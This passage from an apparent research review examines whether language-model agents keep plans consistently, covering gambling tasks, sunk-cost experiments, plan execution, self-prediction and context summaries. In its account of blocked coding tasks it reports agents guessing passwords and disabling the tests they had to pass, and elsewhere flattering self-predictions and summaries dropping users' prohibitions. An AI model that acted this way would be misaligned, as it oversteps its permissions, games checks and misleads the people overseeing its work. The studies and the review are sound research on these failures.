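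The balloon task, a standard psychological test, suits this purpose even better. Each pump of a virtual balloon adds money to a temporary bank, which the player can collect at any time but loses if the balloon bursts. Before stopping, the player learns only that the balloon has not burst, so a single number of pumps is a complete plan. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) gave the task to open-weight models and asked for the number of pumps in advance. It also used a card game in which a losing card ends the round, and had the model commit in advance to the number of cards it would turn over.

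In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) built versions that an agent plays step by step, and varied whether the agent's context contained none, all or a selection of its history. A tester could check dynamic consistency by comparing the number of pumps a model chooses in advance with the number it makes when it decides pump by pump. The tester would have to tell the model the chance of bursting, because in the usual task the burst point is unknown and every safe pump is evidence about it. Comparing agents with and without a record of earlier balloons would then test history-independence. Cao and colleagues used their design to study how closely agents resemble people, and found that memory increased the resemblance mainly by making choices more predictable.

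### Newer models and other gambles

Other experiments do not show a general tendency to bet more after losing. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 bet on a season of English football. These models are much stronger than the six in the slot-machine study, though no longer the best available in late 2026. The task was to maximise long-run growth, which is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of the final bankroll. The optimal stake for a single bet is then a share of the bankroll given by the Kelly criterion,

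f = (rp − (1 − p))/r

where p is the chance of winning and r the profit per pound staked. On the slot machine, f = (2 × 0.3 − 0.7)/2 = −0.05, so a Kelly bettor stays out. The share depends on past results only if they change the estimate of p.

All five models lost money on average, and 6 of the 25 runs ended in ruin. But some runs of the two strongest models responded to losses by betting less, which is a sensible use of history as evidence. One Opus 4.6 run cut its stakes from 25% of the Kelly amount to 15%, and a GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets after concluding that it could not beat the bookmakers. Ruin also had causes other than loss chasing. A Kimi K2.5 run accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on one match after repeated errors in calling its betting tools.

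In a poker experiment reported in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), most models played fewer hands and raised less often as the cost of entering a hand went up. A higher entry cost changes what can still happen, so this adjustment is compatible with history-independence. By contrast, in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model, both now old, bet around 90% of what they had whether the odds were good or poor.

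The opening prompt can affect a model's gambling more than anything that happens later. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Out of a maximum of 50 rounds, the rich persona played 1.1 on average and the poor persona played 37.4. The poor persona's estimate of the risk barely changed from round to round. The personas differed in both starting money and instructions (the rich one was told to preserve wealth, the poor one to take calculated risks), so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

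Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, came closer to isolating the effect of past outcomes. They described earlier gains and losses to 25 models, including QwQ-32B and GLM-5, and asked how much to bet next. Some losses were still open and others were settled. People tend to take more risk after an open loss and less after a settled one. When the results were pooled over all the models, larger settled losses led to higher bets than small ones did, the opposite of the human pattern. This could be loss chasing, but a larger loss also leaves the gambler poorer, and pooling hides differences between models. They also found that the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, distinguished open from settled outcomes. Pushing the activations in either direction left the typical bet unchanged, so the model can represent whether an outcome is settled without basing its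 bet on it.

The strongest sign of history-dependence comes from simulated trading. Investors often sell shares that have risen since purchase and keep those that have fallen, although the purchase price has no bearing on a share's future price. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), the now-obsolete GPT-4o chose to buy in 87% to 90% of trials when its holding was at a loss and to sell in 85% to 97% when it was at a gain. But the price had also fallen in the loss cases, so the model may have expected it to recover. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) controlled for its trading agents' stated expectations and found that they were still more likely to sell shares that had gained, even though the shares' fundamental value was constant and public. Unless the agents acted on something their stated expectations left out, the price they had paid affected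 their choices.

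## Sunk costs and the influence of the transcript

A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no later choice can recover, such as the price a trader paid for a share. The sunk-cost effect occurs when a sunk cost changes a later choice, as when a company finishes a hopeless project so as not to waste what it has spent. Researchers also call this pattern escalation of commitment. Loss chasing in gambling is closely related, and all of these are failures of history-independence.

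A language model's context usually includes a transcript of what it has already done, so its past actions can influence its next step. The hard part is showing that such influence is a mistake.

### Separating sunk costs from evidence

Suppose a company has spent $9 million on a product. Finishing it would cost another $1 million and give a 30% chance of selling it for $3 million. The company loses $9.1 million on average if it finishes and $9 million if it stops, so a company that maximises expected money stops. The $9 million already spent is part of both figures and doesn't affect the choice.

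As with gambling losses, past spending can be evidence about the prospects, and it leaves the company with less money. Work already done also reduces the work that remains. A good control holds all of this fixed. For example, a second company could receive the same half-finished product as a gift, with the same money in the bank and the same information about the market. If an agent finishes the product for the first company and abandons it for the second, the $9 million already spent must be the reason.

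In the four-version test, this is the comparison between the node version and the fresh version. An agent that maximises expected utility apart from its weakness for sunk costs would also violate dynamic consistency, because at the start it would plan to stop if the prospects became this poor, but then it would carry on. If it foresaw this, it would pay for a way to commit itself to stopping.

### An investment task for one model

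*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) ran 6,500 trials on o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. That model is far behind the leading models of late 2026. The trials adapted a 1976 experiment in which Barry Staw found that people put the most new money into a failing investment when they had chosen it themselves.

In the first study, the model played a financial executive. It put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had done over five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two. In half of the trials, a predecessor had made the first investment. The average amounts that the model gave to the division with the earlier investment were:

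| Who made the first investment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model cut funding sharply after bad results, which is a sensible use of the past as evidence. This alone doesn't rule out a sunk-cost effect. The same $10 million had already been spent in all four conditions, and the model might have given the failing division even less without that investment.

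Comparing the two rows tests whether it matters who made the first investment. After bad results, the model gave about half a million dollars less to a division it had chosen than to one its predecessor had chosen, the opposite of Staw's finding. But the rows differ in other ways too. When the model had made the first investment, the prompt included a warning that its job depended on sound judgement. The model also chose its division using the financial data, while the researchers picked the predecessor's division at random.

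In a second study, the model played an adviser to a vice-president who had made the first investment. After bad results, it endorsed none of 500 proposals to put more money into the same division and only 12.6% of proposals to move the money to the other division. Barkett and colleagues take the first figure as further evidence of rational judgement, but a reluctance to approve any plan after bad results would explain both figures.

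### Pairs of agents and personal stakes

The other two studies gave much more dramatic results. In one of them, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money, always after an investment had done badly. Barkett and colleagues counted 99.2% of the decisions as escalation when the copies were equal partners, and 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised.

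This comparison shows an effect of hierarchy, but not how much the money already spent influenced either kind of pair. Equal partners might tend to agree on one division and give it nearly everything, whether or not anyone had invested in it before. To find out, the researchers would need to test pairs that saw the same financial figures without an earlier investment.

The published numbers also conflict. The reported average share of the money that went to consumer products is 0.462 for unequal pairs and 0.992 for equal ones, the same as the escalation rates. The two groups are almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the reported figure is 0.487. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

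In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while a rival was gaining. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay, feared losing their job, and held stock options tied to the declining division. The model gave the declining division 68.95% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in nearly every trial.

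Barkett and colleagues compare this result with an even split, which is not what the model would have chosen without the sunk cost. The stock options give the executive a purely forward-looking reason to support the declining division. So does the risk to the executive's job and reputation, if abandoning the division would look like an admission of failure. A model that played the part well and ignored the past completely could therefore still favour that division. The prompt also describes the executive as a leader confronting sunk costs, which may have encouraged the model to act out the familiar story of a leader who keeps investing because of them.

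The design would be more informative if the researchers kept the persona and its finances but made the executive a newcomer to the company, or kept the twenty years and moved the stock options to the rival division. In the second version, if the model funded the rival division, it would be serving the executive's interests, but if it still funded the old division, the past would be a more likely cause.

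### A null result with a matched control

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) includes the control that these studies lack. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model well behind the best models of late 2026, whether to continue a project, using prompts with and without a sentence about earlier investment in it. The prompts also varied in whether they named the psychological effect under study, whether the scenario came from a textbook or was invented, and whether they gave the model an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one, or none.

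The sentence about earlier investment made no difference in nine of the twelve resulting conditions, each with 160 responses, and a difference of less than two percentage points in the other three. Bose puts the effect in people at about 35 points. The model did respond to such prompts in a separate test of conformity, where it never went along with a group's wrong answer when the prompt described a routine task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment.

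However, the sunk-cost prompts state that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project is more cost-effective. This keeps the evidence the same in both versions but makes the decision easy. The model almost certainly abandoned nearly every project, so a small sunk-cost effect would not show up in its choices. If the earlier investment added 1 to the log odds of continuing, it would raise a 50% chance of continuing to 73%, but a 0.1% chance to only 0.3%.

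Bose's result therefore rules out the kind of effect that people show, which is strong enough to overturn a clear case. A more sensitive test would first improve the project's stated prospects until the model continued the project about half the time without the extra sentence, and then add the sentence.

### Why other studies seem to disagree

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, give a less favourable picture. They list sunk cost among the biases that language models show and, relying on an earlier study, warn that models recommend continuing failing projects when a prompt mentions past spending. Their own experiments pool sunk cost with 29 other biases of judgement, so the averages provide little evidence about any one of them. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all old by the standards of late 2026.

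That study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), tested 20 models, all now obsolete, on paired versions of 30,000 management decisions. It scored each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment, compared with 0.60 for anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate) and 0.48 for framing. A model would score 0.12 if its rating moved from 44% to 50%. The difference is real if it holds up, but much smaller than the warning suggests.

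Both sets of results can be right. Malberg and colleagues asked for answers on 7- or 11-point scales, which can register a slight shift in a model's inclination. Bose asked for a decision that the prompt had already made easy. The studies also used different models, so neither shows how the other's models would have answered its questions.

The design of a test can determine the direction of the result, even for the same model and the same bias. In the market simulation described earlier, GPT-4o tended to sell winning shares but not losing ones, a pattern known as the disposition effect. On Malberg and colleagues' test of this effect, the same model scored −0.84, a strong bias in the opposite direction.

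The most vivid example of sunk-cost reasoning comes from a small study, *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (2024), which asked Llama 3.1, another obsolete model, whether to stay at a casino table where it had been losing. The model chose to stay, giving the reason "I have already invested $500 in chips" and adding that other tables might have worse rules. If all the tables offer the same odds, staying is no worse than moving, so only the sunk-cost reason looks like a mistake. Such reasons are weak evidence of what caused the choice, since a model can produce a familiar human excuse for an answer it would have given anyway.

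Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in all eight models it tested. Together, the matched comparisons suggest that the effect is small in language models when a prompt states the prospects clearly. They do not cover close decisions, or long tasks in which an agent has to judge the prospects for itself.

### Seeing one's own earlier answer

A model's transcript records its opinions as well as its spending. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is less willing to change an answer when it can see that it gave that answer. Their main subject was Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025. They asked it to pick the correct latitude of a city from two options, gave it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy, and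 then asked again. The second prompt showed the model's first answer half of the time and replaced it with "xx" the other half. The same test would not work on people, because they remember what they have just said.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias and also found it in GPT-4o and o1-preview, which are both now obsolete.

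Randomness explains part of the gap. A model that gives one answer 70% of the time will contradict itself in 42% of pairs of independent attempts (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and showing it the first answer lets it avoid this. But randomness does not explain why seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, as measured from the logits. The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model, so the model was not copying whatever answer it was shown.

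The first answer gave the model no new evidence. The same network had produced it from the same question, and any reasoning behind it could be repeated. The options and the advice were the same whether or not the answer was visible. Judged by a description fixed in advance, this is a clear failure of history-independence.

How much harm it does depends on the advice. With two options, a model should switch when an adviser who disagrees is more likely to be right than the model is. If the model is 75% confident and the adviser is 80% accurate, the chance that the first answer is correct falls to

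(0.75 × 0.2)/(0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.43

so the model should switch. If the adviser is 70% accurate, the chance is 0.56 and the model should stay. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models gave opposing advice much more weight than this formula allows. A model can therefore be too attached to its earlier answer and too easily swayed by criticism at the same time, and the two errors partly cancel when someone disagrees with it.

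### Search agents on a false trail

Xiao and Yu (2026) provide the best-controlled evidence on agents carrying out tasks, in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, and gave agents questions that took several searches to answer. One question asks which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. The correct search path leads from the event's delegations to the curator and then to a laboratory. Another path leads from the organising committee to a different person and company, and never reaches the answer.

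Before an agent started, Xiao and Yu filled its context with ten searches along the false trail, written as though the agent had made them. In the control, the context held ten searches of the same form and almost the same length that had turned up only irrelevant documents. These earlier searches did not use up any of the agent's 12 remaining steps. Xiao and Yu then recorded whether the agent made at least one search that led mainly to documents on the right trail:

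| Model | After irrelevant searches | After the false trail |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.0% | 23.5% |

Most of these models are recent, though weaker than the best of late 2026. (Claude Fable 5 was in the study's other tests, but its safety filter blocked the invented search histories.) The false trail made eight of the nine models less likely to change direction, and the control shows that transcript length was not the cause. The effect was modest except in Qwen3-Next.

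Xiao and Yu present this as a version of the sunk-cost effect, but the agent may have good reason to stay on the false trail. The trail contains names and documents that look like leads, and the agent has no indication that they go nowhere, whereas the irrelevant searches offer nothing to follow up. An agent that treated the transcript purely as evidence might well spend its next few steps on the apparent leads. The agent is also told to continue "from where you left off", so it may stay on the trail only to follow instructions.

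A further comparison by Xiao and Yu supports this explanation. They gave agents a written summary of the same ten steps and described the work as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in any of the ten models they tested this way. If the agents persisted in order to justify their own effort, they should have abandoned the work more readily when it was described as a previous assistant's. However, the agents only read the summary and did not do the work themselves, so the comparison tests only the effect of the label.

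In an exploratory test that came closer to real effort, the agents ran their own searches, but the software steered the first five results towards the false trail. In nine of the ten models, at least three quarters of the agents that went on to search freely changed direction, while about half did so in Claude Haiku 4.5. Many agents stopped before that point, so these proportions describe only the ones that kept searching.

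To isolate the effect of sunk effort, a tester could give one agent the transcript of the ten searches and another only a list of what they found. Both agents would then have the same information, but only the first would have a record of the work.

Xiao and Yu also asked agents to state a first guess before searching. This detectably changed accuracy in only one of nine models, GLM-5, where it raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. The result contrasts with Gemma 3 12B's tendency to stick to its answers, perhaps because the search agents could check their guesses against documents. A wrong guess from the user lowered accuracy by 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 15 to 44 points for five other models, but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. An agent may reasonably give weight to a user's guess, since it is some evidence about the answer, but not so much that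 the agent stops looking for evidence against it, as both GPT-5.6 models often did.

### Agents that keep trying

Persistence is harder to judge when an agent's work has brought it closer to its goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which players fill fishing nets with three kinds of sea animal. A half-full net needs fewer animals than an empty one, so past catches justify staying with it, up to a point. The researchers therefore used a mathematical model of the game to estimate how far each player persisted beyond that point. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both well behind the current leading models, showed about as much excess persistence as people. Other models showed anywhere from far less to far more than people did.

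Coding agents often persist when no progress is possible. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took software repair tasks agents could normally solve and added faults that only outside help could fix, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. They tested eight models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B, all smaller or older than the best models of late 2026. In 98.6% of the blocked runs, the agent saw enough evidence to conclude it was stuck, typically within the first ten of its 80 steps. Yet in a third of the runs it continued until it ran out of steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

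Chen and colleagues did not compare the agents with copies that had no failed attempts behind them, so this behaviour may not be a response to sunk costs, though it looks like one. They attribute it to training that rewards finishing the task. An agent trained that way might keep trying even without earlier failures, because it overrates its chances or sees no acceptable way to stop.

Another result from Chen and colleagues favours this explanation. When they added a tool for asking a human for help, along with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. This gave the agents a new option without changing their past. The tool made almost no difference to Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it.

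A direct test would pause an agent once it has enough evidence that its task is blocked, then give the same task to a fresh copy. The copy would receive the facts, for example that the folder is read-only and that the system has refused a request to change this, but no record of the attempts that established them. If the copy asked for help while the original kept trying, the record of failed attempts would be influencing the original's choice. If both kept trying, they would be misjudging what can still happen, which an agent can do without violating history-independence.

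## Whether language-model agents follow their plans and predict their choices

Language-model agents often write a plan before starting a long task. The plan is usually just a list of steps, unlike the complete plans in the $3,000 problem, which specify what the agent will do at every node it might reach. An agent can depart from its written plan for several reasons.

Suppose an agent plans to look for a key in the drawer and then in the cupboard. If it finds the key in the drawer, it can justifiably skip the cupboard, since a complete plan would have included that exception. If the drawer is empty, the plan is still to check the cupboard. An agent that gives up at this point, having learned nothing new about the cupboard, has changed its mind without a reason, and only this kind of departure counts against dynamic consistency. An agent might also still want to open the cupboard but fail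 to do so because it lacks the skill.

### Declared and executed plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents carry out their plans in order. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, open-weight models much weaker than the best of late 2026. Each model first declared one of four planning modes: a fixed list of steps, a list it would revise after every step, a tree of subgoals, or a search among several rival plans. It then wrote a plan, which the researchers put in its context. The model acted in an ordinary agent loop, choosing one action at a time, with nothing to enforce the plan.

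A rule-based checker counted a plan as kept if the agent's actions matched every step in the right order, with any number of extra actions in between. The ranges below cover the three models:

| Tasks | All plans kept | Plans of 4–5 steps kept | Plans of 6–7 steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% |
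| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% |

Longer plans fail more often partly because they have more steps at which to fail. An agent that follows each step with 85% probability follows 44% of its five-step plans to the end, but 32% of its seven-step plans. On Mind2Web, the decline is about what a constant per-step rate would produce, but on ALFWorld it is much steeper for Qwen and Gemma. The measured percentages are also rough. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the checker scored 0.31 and 0.34 against two human annotators, who scored only 0.35 against each other.

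The checker does not separate justified revisions from unexplained ones. In ALFWorld an agent learns where things are only by looking, so skipping a step may be sensible. Oota and colleagues also ran each mode with software that enforced it. Agents that had to follow a fixed list solved 52–56% of the ALFWorld tasks, while agents that could revise the list after every step solved 55–66%, which suggests that revision is often useful in ALFWorld. On the software repairs, however, the fixed list did better for two of the three models.

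A plan had little effect when it was only text in the context. Adding one raised success on ALFWorld by about four percentage points at most, and lowered it on Mind2Web for all three models. Enforcing the plan made a much larger difference. DeepSeek solved 48% of the ALFWorld tasks with a plan in its context, 84% when the software worked through its tree of subgoals, and 92% in search mode, which tries out several plans and keeps the best result.

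An agent with an enforced plan resembles a resolute chooser, but it sticks to the plan because of its software. The model cannot reorder the steps, just as the static-CVaR agent cannot replace its stored threshold. Testing whether such an agent is dynamically consistent therefore requires testing the model and its software together. Even with a fixed list, agents finished every step in only 54–73% of ALFWorld tasks before they ran out of moves.

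### Web agents before and after replanning

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, studied revisions that do have an explanation. They gave agents 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop. Their main model was GPT-5 nano, and they also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small and well behind current models. The agents wrote their plans in ordinary language or in PDDL, a formal planning language. If an agent repeatedly failed at a subgoal, it could replan once. The researchers used a prompt to tell it that the old plan had failed, show it the history, and ask whether to continue from the last success or start again.

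Aghzal and colleagues had GPT-5 nano compare its own plans with plans based on human annotations. For plans written in ordinary language, the share of the agent's steps that matched a human step fell from 70.6% to 65.0% after replanning. For plans written in the formal language, that share stayed at 84.6%, but the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Some of these steps may be missing because the prompt told agents that were continuing an old plan to list only the remaining steps. Agents still completed more subgoals and more whole tasks with the new plans, which they made after seeing how the website behaved.

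These revisions are not evidence against dynamic consistency, because each one followed a failure that the agent had just observed. The comparison with human plans also doesn't measure how far an agent departed from its own earlier plan.

Many of the failures were due to a lack of skill. Even with a correct human plan, GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of tasks, and about a third of its actions left the page unchanged. An agent that can't find the right button may drop a step it would still prefer to carry out.

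A tester could isolate an unexplained departure by saving an agent partway through a task, at a point where everything has gone as the plan assumed. One copy would choose what to do next, which is the node version of the four-version test. Another copy, taken from the start of the task, would choose in advance what to do if it reached that point, which is the commitment version. Neither study made this comparison.

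Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, looked for changes of plan in a setting where the model received no new information from outside. They had two small, old models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, write a list of 60 guesses at people's heights. At each comma, they tried to predict a number eight tokens ahead from the model's internal activations. The predictions were weaker near the start of the list, but later in the list they explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

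Yan and colleagues conclude that a model's implicit plan shifts at first and settles as the model writes more. But a list would also become easier to predict if it fell into a repeating pattern. Being able to predict a number from activations also does not show that the model ranked one plan above another, so the finding is at most indirect evidence of dynamic inconsistency.

### Predicting their own behaviour

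When a model declares a planning mode, it implicitly predicts which mode will work best for it. These predictions were poor. DeepSeek solved 72% of the ALFWorld tasks using the modes it declared, but would have solved 92% by always choosing search. Showing it examples of tasks paired with suitable modes raised its success rate to 79%.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, under various conditions, and asked the models to predict their own rates. The tests covered nine sets of behaviours. They included six small and medium-sized models, among them Llama 3.3 70B, as well as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, three recent models that are no longer the strongest.

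The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship:

| Information available | The model's prediction about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 for the same question about AI agents in general |
| The model's own results in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 for a different model given the same results |
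| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 for the same question about AI agents in general |

When the models were given the exact questions, even the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35. The average of how the other models actually behaved had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's behaviour. The larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves than the smaller ones, though the uncertainty leaves room for a modest improvement.

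Asking models about themselves mainly made their predictions more flattering. Given only a description, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on behaviours where a high rate is harmful. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to a user who objected to a correct answer in any of the subjects tested.

Earlier evidence seemed more favourable. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, all now obsolete, to predict properties of their own answers. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on records of that behaviour did. The researchers took this as evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves.

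An objection to this kind of inference is that models resemble one another, and if most assistants behave alike, a model can predict itself fairly well from general knowledge about assistants. Binder and colleagues tried to rule this out with the second model, but Blandfort and Pawar argue that a model trained on a limited set of records is a weak comparison and that the measured behaviour of many other models is a stronger one. Binder and colleagues' models predicted their response to a single prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's predicted rates across many prompts. Both results can be correct, because a network can compute its answer to one prompt while it reads the prompt, but no single run of the network contains a rate.

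Similarity between models cannot explain every failure, because some behaviours vary widely between models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that, in two tests of whether agents break a policy during a task, nearly all the predictable variation is specific to the model. Models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.11 and 0.22 in those tests, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 for their answers about agents in general. This is little evidence of self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves predicted the same behaviour about as well, at 0.24 and 0.21. The models also saw only how each task began, which makes a long interaction hard to predict.

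An agent that correctly predicts its later choice can plan around it equally well whether the prediction comes from introspection or from general knowledge about assistants. The low correlations therefore matter more for dynamic choice than the failure to beat the controls.

Training could improve these predictions, but it can also change the behaviour being predicted. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict what they had trained on, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training. The gains did not transfer broadly to other behaviours. Repeating the process might not remove the mismatch. Hu and Zhou's rounds of correction, described earlier, converge because each choice depends only on later ones, whereas each round of fine-tuning can change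 all of a model's choices.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives some evidence that a model can introspect. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, inserted the pattern for a concept into the activations of Claude models up to Opus 4.1, which is now old. In the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, the model tended to say it had meant it. Its answers therefore depended on something like a record of its earlier intentions. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable. Recalling an intention is also a different task from predicting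 a future choice.

### How agents carry their past

A long-running agent eventually fills its context, so its software has to decide what to keep. The laboratories' documentation describes several arrangements, which affect the assumptions differently:

| Arrangement | What the agent has when it makes a later choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | everything it has read and written | it can keep to a plan, but sunk costs can also influence it |
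| Automatic summary | whatever the summary includes | a plan may survive without its reason, or not at all |
| Notes in files | whatever it wrote down and opens again | it can keep to a plan if it consults the notes |
| Fresh start | a handoff note, or only the task | it is history-independent if the note covers only what can still happen |

An agent with a full transcript may not use all of it. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026), a guide published by Anthropic, warns that models recall information less accurately as the context grows. Software can also delete parts of a transcript by rule. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes settings that remove old tool results and old blocks of reasoning. Removing the reasoning could leave a record of what the agent decided but not why.

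Agents usually handle long tasks by relying on summaries of earlier work. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns of a conversation, and developers can keep recent turns word for word or supply their own instructions. In the default instructions, as documented in May 2026, Anthropic asked for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." but did not specifically request the reasons for a plan. In its coding agent, Codex CLI, OpenAI instructs the model to include key decisions and constraints in a summary for "another LLM that will resume the task", according to *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which reprints the instructions. OpenAI's current developer interface returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". People cannot read this item, so a tester can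 find out whether a reason survived only by watching what the agent does next.

Anthropic offers a memory tool that lets Claude keep notes in files it can create and edit, and that persist between conversations. The software can also give Claude a fresh start by clearing the context and passing on a handoff note. Anthropic adopted these resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, because it tended to finish tasks too early as its context filled up, and summaries alone did not fix this.

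The early finishing may itself have been a failure of history-independence. An agent would have good reason to wrap up if a full context ended the task. But if the software will make room in the context, a longer transcript doesn't change what the agent can still do, although the agent might not know that. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that fixes like this can become outdated as models improve.

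### How a summary makes a resolute agent naive

Suppose a resolute agent in the $3,000 tree plans to gamble and declines to pay for a commitment. After it survives the 75% risk, its software replaces the transcript with a summary.

If the summary includes both the plan and the earlier risk, the agent can still work out why it planned to gamble. If it includes the plan but not the risk, the agent can't see the reason for the plan, and will gamble only if it trusts the summary over its own comparison of the two options, which now favours the $3,000. If the summary includes only the two options, the agent is in the same position as a fresh copy and takes the $3,000.

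In that last case, the agent has behaved exactly like a naive chooser. Its ranking of lotteries has not changed, and reduction is unaffected, but the agent has lost the information that made it resolute.

An agent that maximises expected utility would not need the lost information if the summary described the two options correctly. But any agent can choose wrongly if a summary omits something that affects what the agent should do next, such as a user's instruction.

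### Goals that drift over long tasks

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries omit rules the agent was given. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, which are capable models but no longer the strongest. The agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, basing their code on it, or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the instructions for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

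On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Opus 4.6. The GPT models may have written most of the later summaries, which could explain some of the increase in omissions over time. A lost rule is also hard to recover, because each new summary draws on the previous one.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints. The next summary left out 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often reconstruct the requirements about what to build from its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary omits the user's restriction and describes the task simply as deleting promotional and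 spam emails. Salle and colleagues report that such restrictions survived only about 17% of the time in that study, which used mostly open-weight models.

Repeatedly summarising a conversation can produce what *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) calls goal drift. The test placed 20 unusual project decisions in a conversation of 88 turns. The full transcript preserved all of them, one round of summarising preserved 91%, and three rounds preserved 46%, compared with the 75% that a steady loss of 9% per round would have left. The model's answers expressed no uncertainty about what was missing and reverted to ordinary defaults, such as a newer version of Python than the one chosen for the project. A fresh agent would probably choose the same defaults, so this is the $3,000 example on a larger scale.

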